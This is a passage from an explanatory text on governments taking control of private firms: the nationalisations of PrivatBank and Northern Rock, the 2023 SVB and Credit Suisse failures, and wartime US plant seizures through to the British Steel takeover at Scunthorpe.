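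Keeping PrivatBank's former owners from regaining it took longer than nationalizing it. In April 2019 a Kyiv court ruled the nationalization unlawful. The International Monetary Fund then made new lending to Ukraine conditional on a law to stop former owners from recovering nationalized banks, and parliament passed one in May 2020. In 2025 the High Court in London found the former owners, Kolomoisky and Boholiubov, liable for defrauding PrivatBank of about $1.9 billion.

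### How Northern Rock's shares came to be worth nothing

Northern Rock, the eighth-largest British bank, funded most of its mortgages by borrowing on financial markets, and that funding dried up in August 2007. In September the BBC revealed that the bank had asked for emergency help, and within days customers withdrew £4.45 billion, about a fifth of its retail deposits. By the end of the year the Bank of England had lent it about £27 billion, and the Treasury had guaranteed another £29 billion of its debts. The government received two private proposals for the bank, but both needed continued public support, and it judged that neither offered taxpayers good value. It nationalized the bank on 22 February 2008.

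Northern Rock's shares still traded at 90 pence, valuing the company at about £379 million. Investors were probably betting in part on continued state support. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Grainger and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2012), two investment funds had built up almost a fifth of the shares during the five months of emergency lending. About 150,000 small shareholders also owned stock. Many had received their shares as staff, or as customers when Northern Rock converted from a building society, a lender owned by its members, in 1997.

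The government left the valuation to an independent accountant, Andrew Caldwell, but the law required him to assume that the state had withdrawn all its support, that it would offer no more beyond ordinary central bank facilities, and that Northern Rock was no longer viable and was in administration, a British insolvency procedure. The Upper Tribunal's *Northern Rock Applicants v Andrew Caldwell and HM Treasury* (2011) sets out his calculation.

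| £ million | Actual balance sheet | Effect of repaying the Bank of England | Adjusted balance sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 106,315 | −29,445 | 76,870 |
| Liabilities | 104,686 | −25,377 | 79,309 |
| Surplus or deficit | 1,629 | −4,068 | −2,440 |

When it was nationalized, Northern Rock owed the Bank of England £25,377 million, including interest. Caldwell assumed Northern Rock would first use £727 million of cash and £1,596 million of government bonds, leaving £23,054 million to raise by selling mortgages. He thought a forced sale would fetch only 85 percent of the mortgages' value in the accounts. It would therefore have had to sell mortgages worth £27,122 million and take a loss of £4,068 million, more than twice its surplus.

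The result depends heavily on the price of the mortgages. If they had sold for their full value in the accounts, the surplus of £1,629 million would have remained. By the same arithmetic, a discount of about 6.6 percent would have eliminated it, less than half the 15 percent that Caldwell used. But the 15 percent discount was not in dispute. The expert for Harbinger, a hedge fund that held preference shares and led the appeal, accepted it for a sale on that scale, and the tribunal thought it was, if anything, generous to shareholders.

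Harbinger argued instead about the meaning of "withdrawn". It proposed that the valuer remove enough mortgages at their accounting value to cancel the debt, which would have preserved the surplus. The tribunal replied that owners of a bank with bad assets would then receive a windfall, because the calculation would value those assets at more than anyone would pay. Harbinger also suggested assuming that the Bank of England had demanded its money but had not yet got it back, so that an administrator could have sold the mortgages over several years for better prices. The tribunal objected that the bank would still be using public money during that time, so shareholders would gain from support that the law required the valuer to ignore.

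More than 440 former Northern Rock shareholders challenged the bank's valuation, and a tribunal rejected their case in 2011. Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal upholds Northern Rock valuation* (2013) reports that the Court of Appeal agreed with the tribunal by two judges to one.

The shareholders also argued that the law itself breached their right to property. They compared the government to someone who saves another person's perishable goods and deserves a reward, but not the goods themselves. The state had charged high interest on its loans and expected to make a profit on the bank. The shareholders also complained that RBS's and HBOS's shareholders had kept some value when the government rescued those banks only months later.

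British courts rejected these arguments in 2009, and the European Court of Human Rights did so in 2012. The European court accepted that a state may normally take property without any compensation only in exceptional circumstances. But it gave governments wide discretion in a financial crisis and asked only whether the policy was "manifestly without reasonable foundation". The state had no duty to lend to Northern Rock. The court reasoned that if shareholders could keep value that public loans had created, the owners and managers of other banks would expect similar help.

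As in the American judgment on AIG, the courts compared what the owners received with what they would have had without state support, and found that they would have had nothing. The British calculation was harsher in one respect, because it assumed that a bank whose assets exceeded its debts on paper had to repay £25 billion at once. The state itself moved many of the mortgages to a public company, which ran them down over years and eventually repaid its government loans in full. This lends some support to the shareholders' claim that the mortgages were worth more than a forced sale would have raised, though only the state's money and willingness to wait made it possible to recover that value.

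An article in the Chicago Journal of International Law criticizes the Strasbourg court for deferring completely to the state and for treating people who had lost their savings the same as investment funds. Nine years after Northern Rock was nationalized, Dennis Grainger was still campaigning for compensation for its small shareholders (*Dennis Grainger update on Northern Rock Small Shareholder Compensation Fight*, 2017). The court has not become more sympathetic to bank shareholders. In *ECHtR rejects as inadmissible shareholders’ complaints about legislation in Hungary restructuring banks* (2020), it announced that its Grand Chamber had unanimously rejected complaints from 237 shareholders in two savings banks that Hungary had placed under central supervision.

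### What made it possible to remove the owners

All the nationalized banks needed public money to survive, which weakened their owners more than anything else. The owners could not threaten to close a bank that would close anyway without the state. Insolvency also gave governments a legal and political defence, because they could say they had taken something worthless. But insolvency is partly a matter of judgment. Northern Rock failed because it could not raise cash, even though its accounts showed more assets than debts. Officials and valuers therefore had some power to decide whether the owners had anything left.

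Most of the governments also needed new laws, which parliaments passed quickly. Japan used its 1998 law eleven days after passing it. The British Parliament passed the Northern Rock legislation on 21 February 2008, and the state owned the bank the next morning. Before that, the government had supported Northern Rock for five months while the owners kept their shares. That delay fits the prediction that owners fare better where no law allows the state to remove them, although the government also spent those months looking for a buyer.

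Britain did not always use its legal power to nationalize a troubled bank. For a year, the 2008 Act let the Treasury take over any British deposit-taking bank, and in September the government used it to nationalize Bradford & Bingley, a mortgage lender whose shareholders also received nothing. Two weeks later, it could have used the same power on RBS but bought new shares in the bank instead. RBS had about £2 trillion in assets and operated in dozens of countries, where a full seizure might have alarmed foreign regulators and trading partners. No one had established that it was insolvent, either. RBS's owners, like Citigroup's, did better than those of a simpler bank, though it is hard to say whether size or complexity protected them.

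New managers for large banks were fairly easy to find. Sandler came to Northern Rock from insurance, and Hester came to RBS from a property company, though he had worked in banking before. Hans Dalborg, who ran Nordbanken during the Swedish crisis, had been an insurance executive. They could run the banks because thousands of branch staff, lenders and technicians stayed on. These cases are consistent with the bargaining theory, since shareholders had no knowledge to withhold and the departing chief executives evidently had little that their successors could not learn.

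The evidence is strongest for ordinary banks, whose deposits, payments and loans follow established procedures. No bank on this list depended on a founder's technical knowledge, so the cases can't show what a government would do if such a founder threatened to leave. The list also makes states look stricter than they are, because it leaves out banks whose owners found new capital in time, such as Barclays and SEB.

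Creditors usually fared much better than owners. Sweden guaranteed all its banks' debts in 1992, Japan protected the Long-Term Credit Bank's depositors and bondholders, and Britain repaid Northern Rock's savers in full. As in the American rescues, governments feared that losses for creditors would start a run, a danger that losses for shareholders did not pose.

Some creditors took losses, mostly those who ranked low or had ties to the owners. In 2010 Anglo Irish offered 20 cents on the euro to holders of some of its subordinated bonds, which rank behind ordinary debt. Those who accepted also had to vote to let the bank buy out everyone else for one cent per thousand euros. An English court ruled in 2012 that this pressure was unlawful. Ukraine imposed a bail-in on PrivatBank's international bondholders and on creditors it linked to the owners, while ordinary depositors kept their money.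 Denmark went further after its general guarantee expired. When Amagerbanken failed in 2011, a state agency took over its business, and even senior bondholders and large depositors faced an initial loss of about 41 percent on claims the guarantee scheme did not cover.

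## What the bank failures of 2023 showed about the post-2008 rules

When Denmark made Amagerbanken's senior bondholders share its losses in 2011, governments were agreeing on rules that would let them do the same at the world's largest banks. Those rules had their first big test in March 2023, when depositors rushed to withdraw their money from several American banks and then from Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank. In *Lessons from the 2023 banking turmoil* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, calls this the worst period of banking stress since the crisis that began in 2007. The four main casualties had combined assets of more than $1 trillion.

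### How regulators planned to close a global bank

A large bank has to write a resolution plan in normal times, showing how its critical functions could continue if it failed. Regulators from the main countries where it operates meet to agree what each would do. A 2015 FSB standard also requires the most important global banks to carry enough equity and long-term debt to absorb very large losses. Since 2022 the minimum has been 18 percent of risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky assets more heavily than safe ones.

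The parent company, which has no depositors, issues this debt and lends the money to the banks it owns. If one of those banks loses 12, the parent cancels 12 of what the bank owes it, and the bank keeps serving its customers. The parent can then no longer repay its own bondholders, so it fails. Regulators call this strategy "single point of entry" because they intervene only at the parent company. The arrangement separates long-term bondholders from short-term lenders in advance, which officials could not do in 2008. It also reverses what happened at Continental Illinois, where the parent's bondholders escaped losses.

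The FDIC set out the American version in *Resolution of Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (2013). It is a fallback, and the law firm Freshfields explains that officials must first decide that an ordinary bankruptcy would seriously damage the country's financial stability. Former FDIC chairman Martin Gruenberg, in remarks reported by Dodd Frank Update, said the agency would then move the parent's subsidiaries into a temporary bridge company under its control, and they would stay open. According to American Banker's *How the FDIC's Big Bank Resolution Strategy Has Evolved*, the shareholders would lose everything and the managers at fault would lose their jobs. The parent's bondholders would eventually receive shares in the successor.

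Under Switzerland's plan, its financial regulator, FINMA, would cancel the parent's shares over a weekend, turn its bonds into new shares and reopen the same bank on Monday under new managers, without using a bridge company. In both countries the bank might still need central bank loans for a while, because depositors could keep leaving even after it had fresh capital.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was not on the list of global banks, so the rules on loss-absorbing debt did not apply to it. It had $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022 and served mostly technology start-ups and their investors. Deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per customer, and about 94 percent of SVB's deposits were uninsured because companies kept millions in a single account. The bank had put much of this money into long-term bonds, which fell in value as interest rates rose. By the end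 of 2022, the bonds it meant to hold to maturity had lost about $15 billion in value. Because it did not plan to sell them, SVB did not have to deduct this loss from its equity of about $16 billion.

On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. The next day customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and by the following morning they were trying to withdraw another $100 billion. Continental Illinois had taken ten days to lose 30 percent of its funding. California's regulator closed SVB on Friday 10 March.

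At first the FDIC treated SVB's collapse as an ordinary bank failure. Insured depositors would have their money by Monday, while uninsured depositors would get a part payment within a week and a claim on whatever the assets fetched. The uninsured depositors would probably have recovered most of their money in the end, but many needed it to pay wages that week, and officials feared that uninsured depositors at other banks would run too. On Sunday 12 March Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen approved the systemic-risk exception to least-cost resolution. The FDIC then protected all deposits at SVB, including the $13.3 billion in its ten largest accounts. It did the same at Signature, a New York bank with about $110 billion in assets that the state's regulator closed the same day.

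SVB's owners got no such help. Its parent company filed for bankruptcy on 17 March, leaving shareholders with practically nothing and bondholders, who were owed about $3.4 billion, competing for what remained. The FDIC kept about $1.9 billion that the parent had on deposit at the bank, and the parent sued to get it back. The chief executive, Greg Becker, lost his job, and in January 2025 the FDIC sued 17 former officers and directors for mismanaging the bank. But the agency had offered most of the staff 45 days' work at one and a half times their normal pay, much as it had paid Continental's loan officers to stay. Tim Mayopoulos, a former head of Fannie Mae, ran the bridge bank for two weeks, until the FDIC sold most of the business to First Citizens, a North Carolina bank.

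The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), a review of how the authorities handled the crisis, concludes that the American banks went through resolution without a bailout of shareholders or unsecured creditors. That is right about shareholders and bondholders, but not about uninsured depositors, who are also unsecured creditors and were by far the largest group of them at SVB. The review also argues that the banks would have benefited from more long-term debt. SVB had $3.4 billion of bonds, too little to cover a failure that the FDIC first expected to cost it about $20 billion.

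The law made other banks pay for the exception. In November 2023 the FDIC put the cost of protecting uninsured depositors at SVB and Signature at $16.3 billion. It charged about 114 banking groups in proportion to their uninsured deposits above $5 billion. The charge came to about 0.27 percent of those deposits over two years, so a bank with $105 billion of uninsured deposits would have paid about $270 million. This was partly fair, because banks with many uninsured deposits gained most from the guarantee, but well-run banks paid at the same rate as badly run ones.

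The Federal Reserve also began lending to banks for up to a year against government-backed bonds, counting the bonds at face value. A bond that would have sold for 85 could secure a loan of 100. Any eligible bank could apply, however careless it had been. This resembles the broad help that Farhi and Tirole's model predicts when many banks are in trouble together.

First Republic, a San Francisco bank with many wealthy customers, lasted until 1 May. In March eleven large banks had deposited $30 billion with it to try to restore confidence. When that failed to stop the withdrawals, the FDIC sold the bank to JPMorgan Chase, which took over all the deposits but not the bank's bonds or shares. The FDIC needed no exception this time because JPMorgan's bid was the cheapest option, though the FDIC still expected to lose about $13 billion. American law normally forbids a bank with more than a tenth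 of the country's deposits to buy another bank, but it exempts purchases of failing banks, which allowed JPMorgan, already the largest American bank, to grow.

The FDIC has since moved further towards quick sales. Travis Hill, then its acting chairman, argued that bridge banks lose value quickly and that the FDIC should aim to sell a failed bank over a weekend, according to FindKnowDo's *FDIC Acting Chair Details Overhaul of Bank Resolution Framework*. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan Cromwell Discusses FDIC Update on Resolution Planning for Large Banks* (2026) reports that he also questioned whether the largest groups should have to file a separate plan for their insured banks, since those banks would stay open under single point of entry.

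### Why Switzerland did not use its plan for Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse was on the list of global banks and had everything the new rules required. In October 2022, as rumours about its solvency spread on social media, customers and trading partners withdrew up to 15 billion francs a day. The bank survived without central bank help. A second run began days after SVB failed, when Credit Suisse delayed its annual report and its largest shareholder ruled out putting in more money. On 15 March 2023, it asked the Swiss National Bank for 50 billion francs in support.

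FINMA had been preparing for a resolution since the previous summer, and by Saturday 18 March it had sent near-final documents to foreign regulators. At the end of 2022 Credit Suisse had core capital of about 35 billion francs against risk-weighted assets of about 250 billion, or 14 percent. The plan would have roughly tripled that capital by writing off 16 billion francs of the bank's riskiest bonds and converting more than 50 billion francs of other bonds into shares. FINMA estimated that the ratio would rise to about 44 percent, several times what large banks normally hold. On Sunday the government instead announced a sale to UBS, the country's largest bank.

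| | Prepared resolution | Sale to UBS |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Lose everything | Received UBS shares worth 3 billion francs |
| Holders of the riskiest bonds, 16 billion francs | Lose everything | Lost everything |
| Holders of other loss-absorbing bonds, over 50 billion francs | Become the new owners | Kept their bonds |
| Depositors | Keep their money | Kept their money |
| Top managers | Replaced | Came under UBS, which took control |
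| Public support | Central bank loans of up to 100 billion francs, with a state guarantee | Central bank loans of up to 200 billion francs, half of them with a state guarantee, and cover for up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses |

The Swiss authorities thought a sale was more likely to restore confidence. Credit Suisse already met its capital requirements and customers were leaving anyway, so there was reason to doubt that much more capital would stop them. The Financial Stability Board also lists fears that bondholders' losses would spread trouble to other banks and that converting bonds might run into legal difficulties abroad. According to BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023), Finance Minister Karin Keller-Sutter did not want Switzerland to experiment by being the first country to close a global bank. Her position is understandable,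 because Switzerland would have borne much of the damage if the experiment had failed, while other countries would have shared the benefit of seeing it work.

The Financial Stability Board nevertheless concludes that its framework is sound. Foreign regulators had told it they were ready to support the resolution, and FINMA planned to carry it out that Sunday if the two banks did not agree. The board is judging its own rules, but the preparations were real. The episode casts doubt on whether a government will choose resolution when it has another option, and FINMA itself regards resolution as a last resort.

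The shareholders' 3 billion francs, about 40 percent of Credit Suisse's market value at Friday's close, is harder to justify. An emergency decree had denied both banks' shareholders a vote on the merger. But the sale still needed the agreement of Credit Suisse's board, which knew that the government wanted to avoid a resolution. This probably gave the board some leverage, as the guarantee of Bear Stearns's trades gave its shareholders in 2008.

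UBS's owners also benefited. UBS recorded an accounting gain of about $29 billion because it paid so much less than Credit Suisse's book value, though it also took on years of restructuring costs. More than half of that gain came from the write-off of the bonds. The public lost no money. Credit Suisse had repaid the state-guaranteed loans by the end of May 2023. The state had also agreed to cover losses after UBS absorbed the first 5 billion francs, but UBS gave up this protection in August.

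### The court case over the bonds

FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write its Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds down to zero. These bonds pay high interest because investors can lose their money before the bank fails. Their holders rank ahead of shareholders in an ordinary bankruptcy, but in this rescue they got nothing while shareholders got 3 billion francs. The day after the sale, the European Union's bank regulators announced that shareholders would lose first in their own cases.

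FINMA based the write-off on a clause in the bonds' terms that allowed one if the bank needed extraordinary public support to survive, and on an emergency ordinance that the government amended on the day of the sale. About 3,000 investors appealed. In October 2025 Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court ruled for them in a test case (*Press release regarding judgment B-2334/2023*, 2025). It held that the contractual conditions for a write-off had not been met, because Credit Suisse had enough capital and the public support only supplied cash. It also found that no statute gave FINMA the power to cancel the bonds, and that the relevant part of the emergency ordinance was unconstitutional.

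The ruling cancelled FINMA's order but did not decide whether the bondholders get their bonds back. FINMA (2025) announced an appeal to the Federal Supreme Court, and the lower court suspended all the other cases until the appeal is over (*Suspension of AT1 cases*, 2025). The appeal was still pending in late October 2026, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026). Clancy and Wilkes (2025), in *UBS and the legal labyrinth of Credit Suisse’s AT1 debt*, point out that UBS could owe billions if the bondholders win, though this is far from certain.

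Other courts have ruled in the Swiss government's favour. In July 2026 a US appeals court rejected a suit by bondholders because Switzerland had acted as a regulator and not as a commercial player in the market (Corriere del Ticino, *AT1 Credit Suisse, respinto negli USA il ricorso contro la Confederazione*, 2026). The Swiss Federal Supreme Court has upheld the use of emergency powers in the rescue and dismissed a claim for damages against the state (Feller and Frey, *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger*, 2026). It has also upheld the finance ministry's decision to cut or cancel bonuses for Credit Suisse's top three levels of management (*Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut*, 2026). Both Swiss rulings favour the government's handling of the crisis, but cancelling 16 billion francs of bonds interferes with property much more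 seriously than withholding bonuses.

### How much capital UBS should hold

Switzerland dealt with Credit Suisse's failure by selling the bank to UBS, its only large Swiss rival. UBS's assets now exceed the country's annual output, and no other Swiss bank could buy it if it failed. The government therefore wants UBS to be able to survive heavy losses on its own, especially losses at its foreign subsidiaries.

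Suppose UBS's Swiss parent bank owns foreign subsidiaries worth 100. Under the current rules it backs them with about 45 of hard equity and can use AT1 bonds for another 17. If the subsidiaries fall in value by 60, the loss uses up all the equity and most of the AT1 bonds. With 90 of equity, the parent would have 30 left, so it could then sell a subsidiary at a poor price in a crisis without becoming insolvent.

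The government proposed 100 percent equity. UBS and several business associations preferred a compromise of at least 50 percent equity, with AT1 bonds for the rest. That would have relied heavily on the kind of bond now before the Supreme Court. On 23 September 2026 the Council of States, the upper house of parliament, chose 90 percent by 29 votes to 16, according to trend's *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament* (2026). UBS had warned that this would do lasting harm to its competitiveness. It expects the rule to add about $16 billion to the equity its main bank must hold, according to EconoTimes' *Swiss Lawmakers Advance 90% Capital Proposal for Foreign Subsidiaries* (2026).

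On 24 November a committee of the lower house, the National Council, also backed 90 percent, but only by 13 votes to 12. Bilanz's *Nationalratskommission bestätigt dickeren UBS-Kapitalpuffer* (2026) reports that the full house will take up the bill in its December session. If it agrees with the upper house, parliament will have passed the bill, though opponents could still force a referendum. If not, the two houses will probably settle their differences in spring 2027.

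UBS has the option of leaving Switzerland, and a similar option helped HSBC in Britain. Foy (2026), in *‘Switzerland has spoken’. Will UBS leave?*, describes choices for UBS that range from holding back billions of dollars in extra capital to shrinking its business abroad. Lawmakers have so far given UBS little of what it asked for. They may doubt that it would leave, and they may also mind less if it shrinks now that Switzerland has just lost its other global bank.

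### Whether the rescues contradict the price evidence

Berndt, Duffie and Zhu found that creditors of the largest American banks had become less confident of a bailout since 2008. Four large banks then failed, and most of their creditors lost nothing. The two findings can be reconciled, because Berndt, Duffie and Zhu still estimated the chance of a bailout at about 87 percent after the reforms. If one investor had thought a rescue of Credit Suisse's ordinary bondholders 95 percent likely and another 80 percent, the rescue would have been only about 1.2 times as likely on the first estimate as on the second, so it would be weak evidence of which investor was right.

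In mid-March, just before the sale, the yearly fee for insuring Credit Suisse's senior bonds rose above 10 percent of the insured amount. If bondholders stood to lose 60 percent of their money without a bailout, that fee implies about a 17 percent chance each year that they would take the loss, ignoring any reward to the seller for bearing risk. Investors who felt sure of a rescue would not have paid so much. The AT1 bonds traded on the Friday before the sale at about 5 billion francs in total, less than a third of their face value, so their holders expected heavy but not total losses.

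In the United States, SVB's bondholders lost heavily, as the reforms intended, but the government protected its uninsured depositors, which the law had not promised. The price studies use bonds and default insurance on the largest banks, so they could not have detected a change in what depositors at a regional bank expected. Yellen told Congress a few days after the rescue that uninsured depositors at other banks would get the same treatment only if officials again found a risk to the whole system. A company with millions in a mid-sized bank still has better reason to expect a rescue than it had before March 2023.

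## Records of governments seizing private plants in wars and strikes

Besides failing banks, governments have taken control of solvent factories, mines and railways, mostly in wartime and often because a strike had stopped work the state needed. Owners usually kept legal title and got the plant back, and most managers kept their jobs throughout.

The fullest record comes from the United States. *Presidential Seizure in Labor Disputes* (Blackman, 1967) lists 71 times a president seized a business during a labour dispute. According to Ragan's review, *Presidential Seizure in Labor Disputes by John L. Blackmun* (1968), the earliest was Abraham Lincoln's seizure of the Philadelphia and Reading Railroad in 1864, and most of the others also came in wartime. *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020) counts more than four dozen during the Second World War, about two-thirds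 of Blackman's total. The Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts 28 by President Harry Truman between April 1945 and August 1946, a year after Japan's surrender. Presidents evidently kept using the power as long as a wartime law allowed it.

In 49 of the 71 cases, officials had to enforce a ruling that the union or the employer contested, so keeping the plant open was usually not their only aim. Blackman's list leaves out disputes that were settled by the threat of seizure alone, so it probably understates how much the power to seize plants mattered. The table gives the length and outcome of six well-known American seizures.

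| Seizure | Reason | Length | Who ran the business | What the owners got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1917–20 | Wartime congestion | 26 months | Federal managers, mostly railway officials | Rent based on earlier profits |
| Soft-coal mines, 1946–47 | Miners' strike | 13 months | Existing managers | The mines back, then a costlier union contract |
| Montgomery Ward, April 1944 | Defiance of a labour ruling, then a strike | Under 2 weeks | Commerce Department | The properties back |
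| Montgomery Ward, December 1944 | The same | Nearly 10 months | Army | The properties back |
| Railways, 1948 | Threatened strike | 2 months | Existing managers | Profits and dividends as usual |
| Steel mills, 1952 | Threatened strike | 8 weeks | Company presidents | The mills back, by court order |

Seizure usually got strikers back to work. *Government Seizures in Labor Disputes* (Willcox and Landis, 1948) cites the labour economist Edwin Witte's finding that wartime strikers returned in every case except the hard-coal miners in 1945, though some took a long time. Soft-coal miners walked out again in June 1943, although the government had held their mines since 1 May.

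### How a seizure worked

A seizure began with an executive order for an official, usually the secretary of war or of the navy, to take possession of a plant and operate it. The standard order gave the official power over the company's property, contracts, hiring and sales. But most orders also included an instruction to let the managers carry on "to the maximum degree possible". According to Willcox and Landis, orders omitted it when the company's own disobedience had caused the seizure.

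Often the company's president or another executive became the government's manager. A flag, some placards and a few officers showed the workers that the United States was now in charge. Contracts stayed in force and the company went on paying taxes. Wages stayed the same unless the War Labor Board, which ruled on wartime labour disputes, approved a change. Workers could still bargain through a union and resign individually, but they could not strike. In an order of 3 November, Roosevelt (1944) told the secretary of war to give up control within 60 days of finding that a plant had regained its earlier efficiency.

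Willcox and Landis thought it "highly impracticable" to put government officials in every management post of a business that had to keep running. Keeping the existing managers avoided that problem but made it harder to tell who had earned the profits. Officials needed separate accounts for the period of government control because they might later have to settle claims about it.

According to Witte, wartime owners generally kept any profits from the period of seizure, while the government bore any losses. An owner whose plant earned nothing during a strike could therefore profit once a seizure ended the strike, without risking a loss. Willcox and Landis objected that this could tempt owners to prolong a seizure, since they could hold out against the union and still make money. Railway unions made a similar complaint in 1948, when the army took over the railways. Their members lost the right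 to strike, while the companies went on running the trains and paying dividends.

A Virginia court was stricter in 1947, after the state seized a ferry company during a strike. It ruled that the owner should get the fair rental value of the ferries, taking into account that the owner could not have run them during the strike. If the plant in the example would rent for only 1 a month while its workers were on strike, the owner would get 1 and the state could keep 7. The judges in the AIG and Northern Rock cases reasoned similarly.

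Even a nominal seizure could entitle owners to compensation. In 1951 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had taken the Pewee Coal Company's mine in 1943, though the company's own managers had run it throughout. The government had to pay about $2,200 for a wage increase it had imposed.

### Railways and coal mines

The railway seizure of 1917 went much further than most later ones. Eight months after the United States entered the First World War, loaded freight cars were jamming the eastern ports, and the competing railways had failed to clear them. President Woodrow Wilson took over the whole network under a clause in a 1916 army spending law, the same clause Truman used in 1948. Congress then promised the owners rent of about $900 million a year, equal to their average operating income over the three years to June 1917.

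Wilson's treasury secretary, William McAdoo, removed the railway presidents from command in 1918 and replaced them mostly with experienced railway officials. The government therefore changed the leadership without losing the expertise below it. Owners benefited because the rent protected them when costs rose faster than fares. The public lost more than $1 billion before the railways returned to their owners in March 1920.

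In the coal industry, the government found it easier to take control from the owners than to make the miners work. Under the regulations of 1943, a company officer normally ran each mine for the government while remaining on the company's staff. Officials could replace an officer who refused to cooperate, but not hundreds of thousands of miners. When Truman seized the soft-coal mines in May 1946, his interior secretary gave the union a pay rise and a welfare fund the owners had refused, financed by a charge of five cents a ton.

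The miners struck again that November, this time with the government as their employer. A court fined the union $3.5 million, and the miners went back in December. The Supreme Court later cut the fine to $700,000 on condition that the union obeyed. Soon after the owners recovered the mines in 1947, they agreed to pay ten cents a ton. This fits Hart and Moore's theory, though the miners' strength came more from acting together than from rare skills.

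### Montgomery Ward

Sewell Avery, the chairman of Montgomery Ward, obstructed the government more openly than most executives. His company sold goods by mail and through 600 stores and supplied a fifth of the manufactured products that American farmers bought. It had described itself as essential to the war in order to get scarce materials, but when the War Labor Board told it to renew a union contract at its Chicago warehouse, its lawyers argued that its main business had little to do with the war. Firms may therefore exaggerate or play down their importance depending on what they want from the state.

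The union struck on 12 April 1944, and Roosevelt ordered the seizure on 25 April. Avery, who was nearly 70, refused to get up from his chair. Attorney General Francis Biddle had soldiers carry him out of the building, and a photograph appeared on front pages nationwide. In a Gallup poll, about 60 percent of Americans said the seizure was a mistake, and the government returned the properties in less than two weeks. Waxman and Weitzman point out that the seizure had achieved little, because Avery could still manage most of the company by telephone.

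Avery went on defying the board. In a statement published by the American Presidency Project, Roosevelt accused the company of fighting its employees' unions throughout the war. In late December he had the army take over its operations in nine cities, including Chicago, until October 1945. The order let officials use operating income to pay workers back wages, so the owners bore some of the cost of Avery's defiance. A district court ruled the seizure illegal and an appeals court disagreed, but the Supreme Court never settled the question because the government returned the properties before it ruled. Avery remained chairman until 1955.

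Some other defiant or incompetent managers did lose control of their plants. In 1942 the government seized S. A. Woods, a Massachusetts machinery maker that had disobeyed the labour board, and brought in another manufacturer to run it. The same year the navy took over Brewster Aeronautical, which was building warplanes too slowly, installed new managers and gave the company back within weeks. Replacing the managers did not fix production, and the navy cancelled Brewster's contracts in 1944.

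### How the steel companies got their mills back

In April 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union was about to strike for higher pay. The companies would not agree to the raise unless the government allowed larger price increases than it wanted to. Hours before the strike, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the company presidents to run the mills for the government. According to the court's summary on Justia, a legal database, the order relied on the president's general powers rather than any specific statute. Truman reported the seizure to Congress, which took no action.

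The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled for them by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had it from neither. Being commander in chief did not entitle Truman to take private property to keep the mills working. Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes when it passed the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, but had decided against it. The act instead lets a president ask a court to halt a strike for up to 80 days.

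Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result, but his separate opinion has had more influence than Black's. He sorted presidential acts into three categories:

- When Congress has authorized an act, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest.
- When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the answer may depend on events.
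- When the president acts against the wishes of Congress, the power is at its weakest, and a court can uphold the act only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the weakest category because Congress had provided other ways to deal with strikes. The appeals court in the Montgomery Ward case, by contrast, had relied on a 1943 law that let the president seize plants useful to the war. Truman's lawyers copied much of their constitutional argument from the government's briefs in that case. In his dissent, Chief Justice Fred Vinson pointed out that Jackson and another justice in the majority had taken a broader view of presidential power as attorneys general.

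After the ruling returned the mills to the companies, 560,000 steelworkers walked out, stopping steel production. The strike lasted 53 days and ended on essentially the terms the union had proposed four months earlier. The war effort survived, so Truman had probably overestimated how soon a stoppage would do serious harm.

### What presidents could still do

*Youngstown* left Congress free to authorize seizures. Under the Selective Service Act of 1948, a president could order military goods from a factory and take it over if it refused to supply them. The Defense Production Act of 1950 let the government requisition equipment and materials, and later land and buildings, with compensation. Truman's lawyers admitted that the government had not met these laws' conditions, and they thought the Defense Production Act's procedure was too slow for the emergency.

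Congress later let the requisition powers in the Defense Production Act lapse. The act still lets a president make companies accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other orders. This is its main remaining power over production, and Congress has to renew it from time to time. A president can also allocate scarce materials and facilities. If a factory can make 100 machines a month and the government orders 60, private customers who ordered 90 get only 40 that month and cannot claim damages for the delay. A company that wilfully disobeys commits a crime, but the maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

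A priority order lets the state get a firm's output without taking over the firm, so officials do not need to find new managers. The owners also lose much less than they would in a seizure, because they keep control and get paid. But the order works only if the firm's staff do the work, so it does little in a strike, when the company may want to fill the order but cannot. No president since Truman has seized an industry to stop a strike.

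### British Steel at Scunthorpe

At Scunthorpe, in northern England, it was the owner who wanted to stop production. The Chinese steelmaker Jingye bought British Steel in 2020. By 2025 it said the company was losing about £700,000 a day, and it was considering closing the two blast furnaces, the last in Britain to make steel from raw materials. It had also stopped ordering enough raw materials to keep them running. A blast furnace that has gone cold is difficult and expensive to restart, so the government had little time to act.

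On Saturday 12 April 2025, Parliament returned from its holiday and passed an emergency law in one day. The law let the business secretary give orders to steel companies, require them to keep staff on and enter their sites by force if necessary. Officials arranged supplies of coal and iron ore, and the existing workforce kept the furnaces burning. Jingye still owned the shares, but it could no longer carry out any threat to close the plant.

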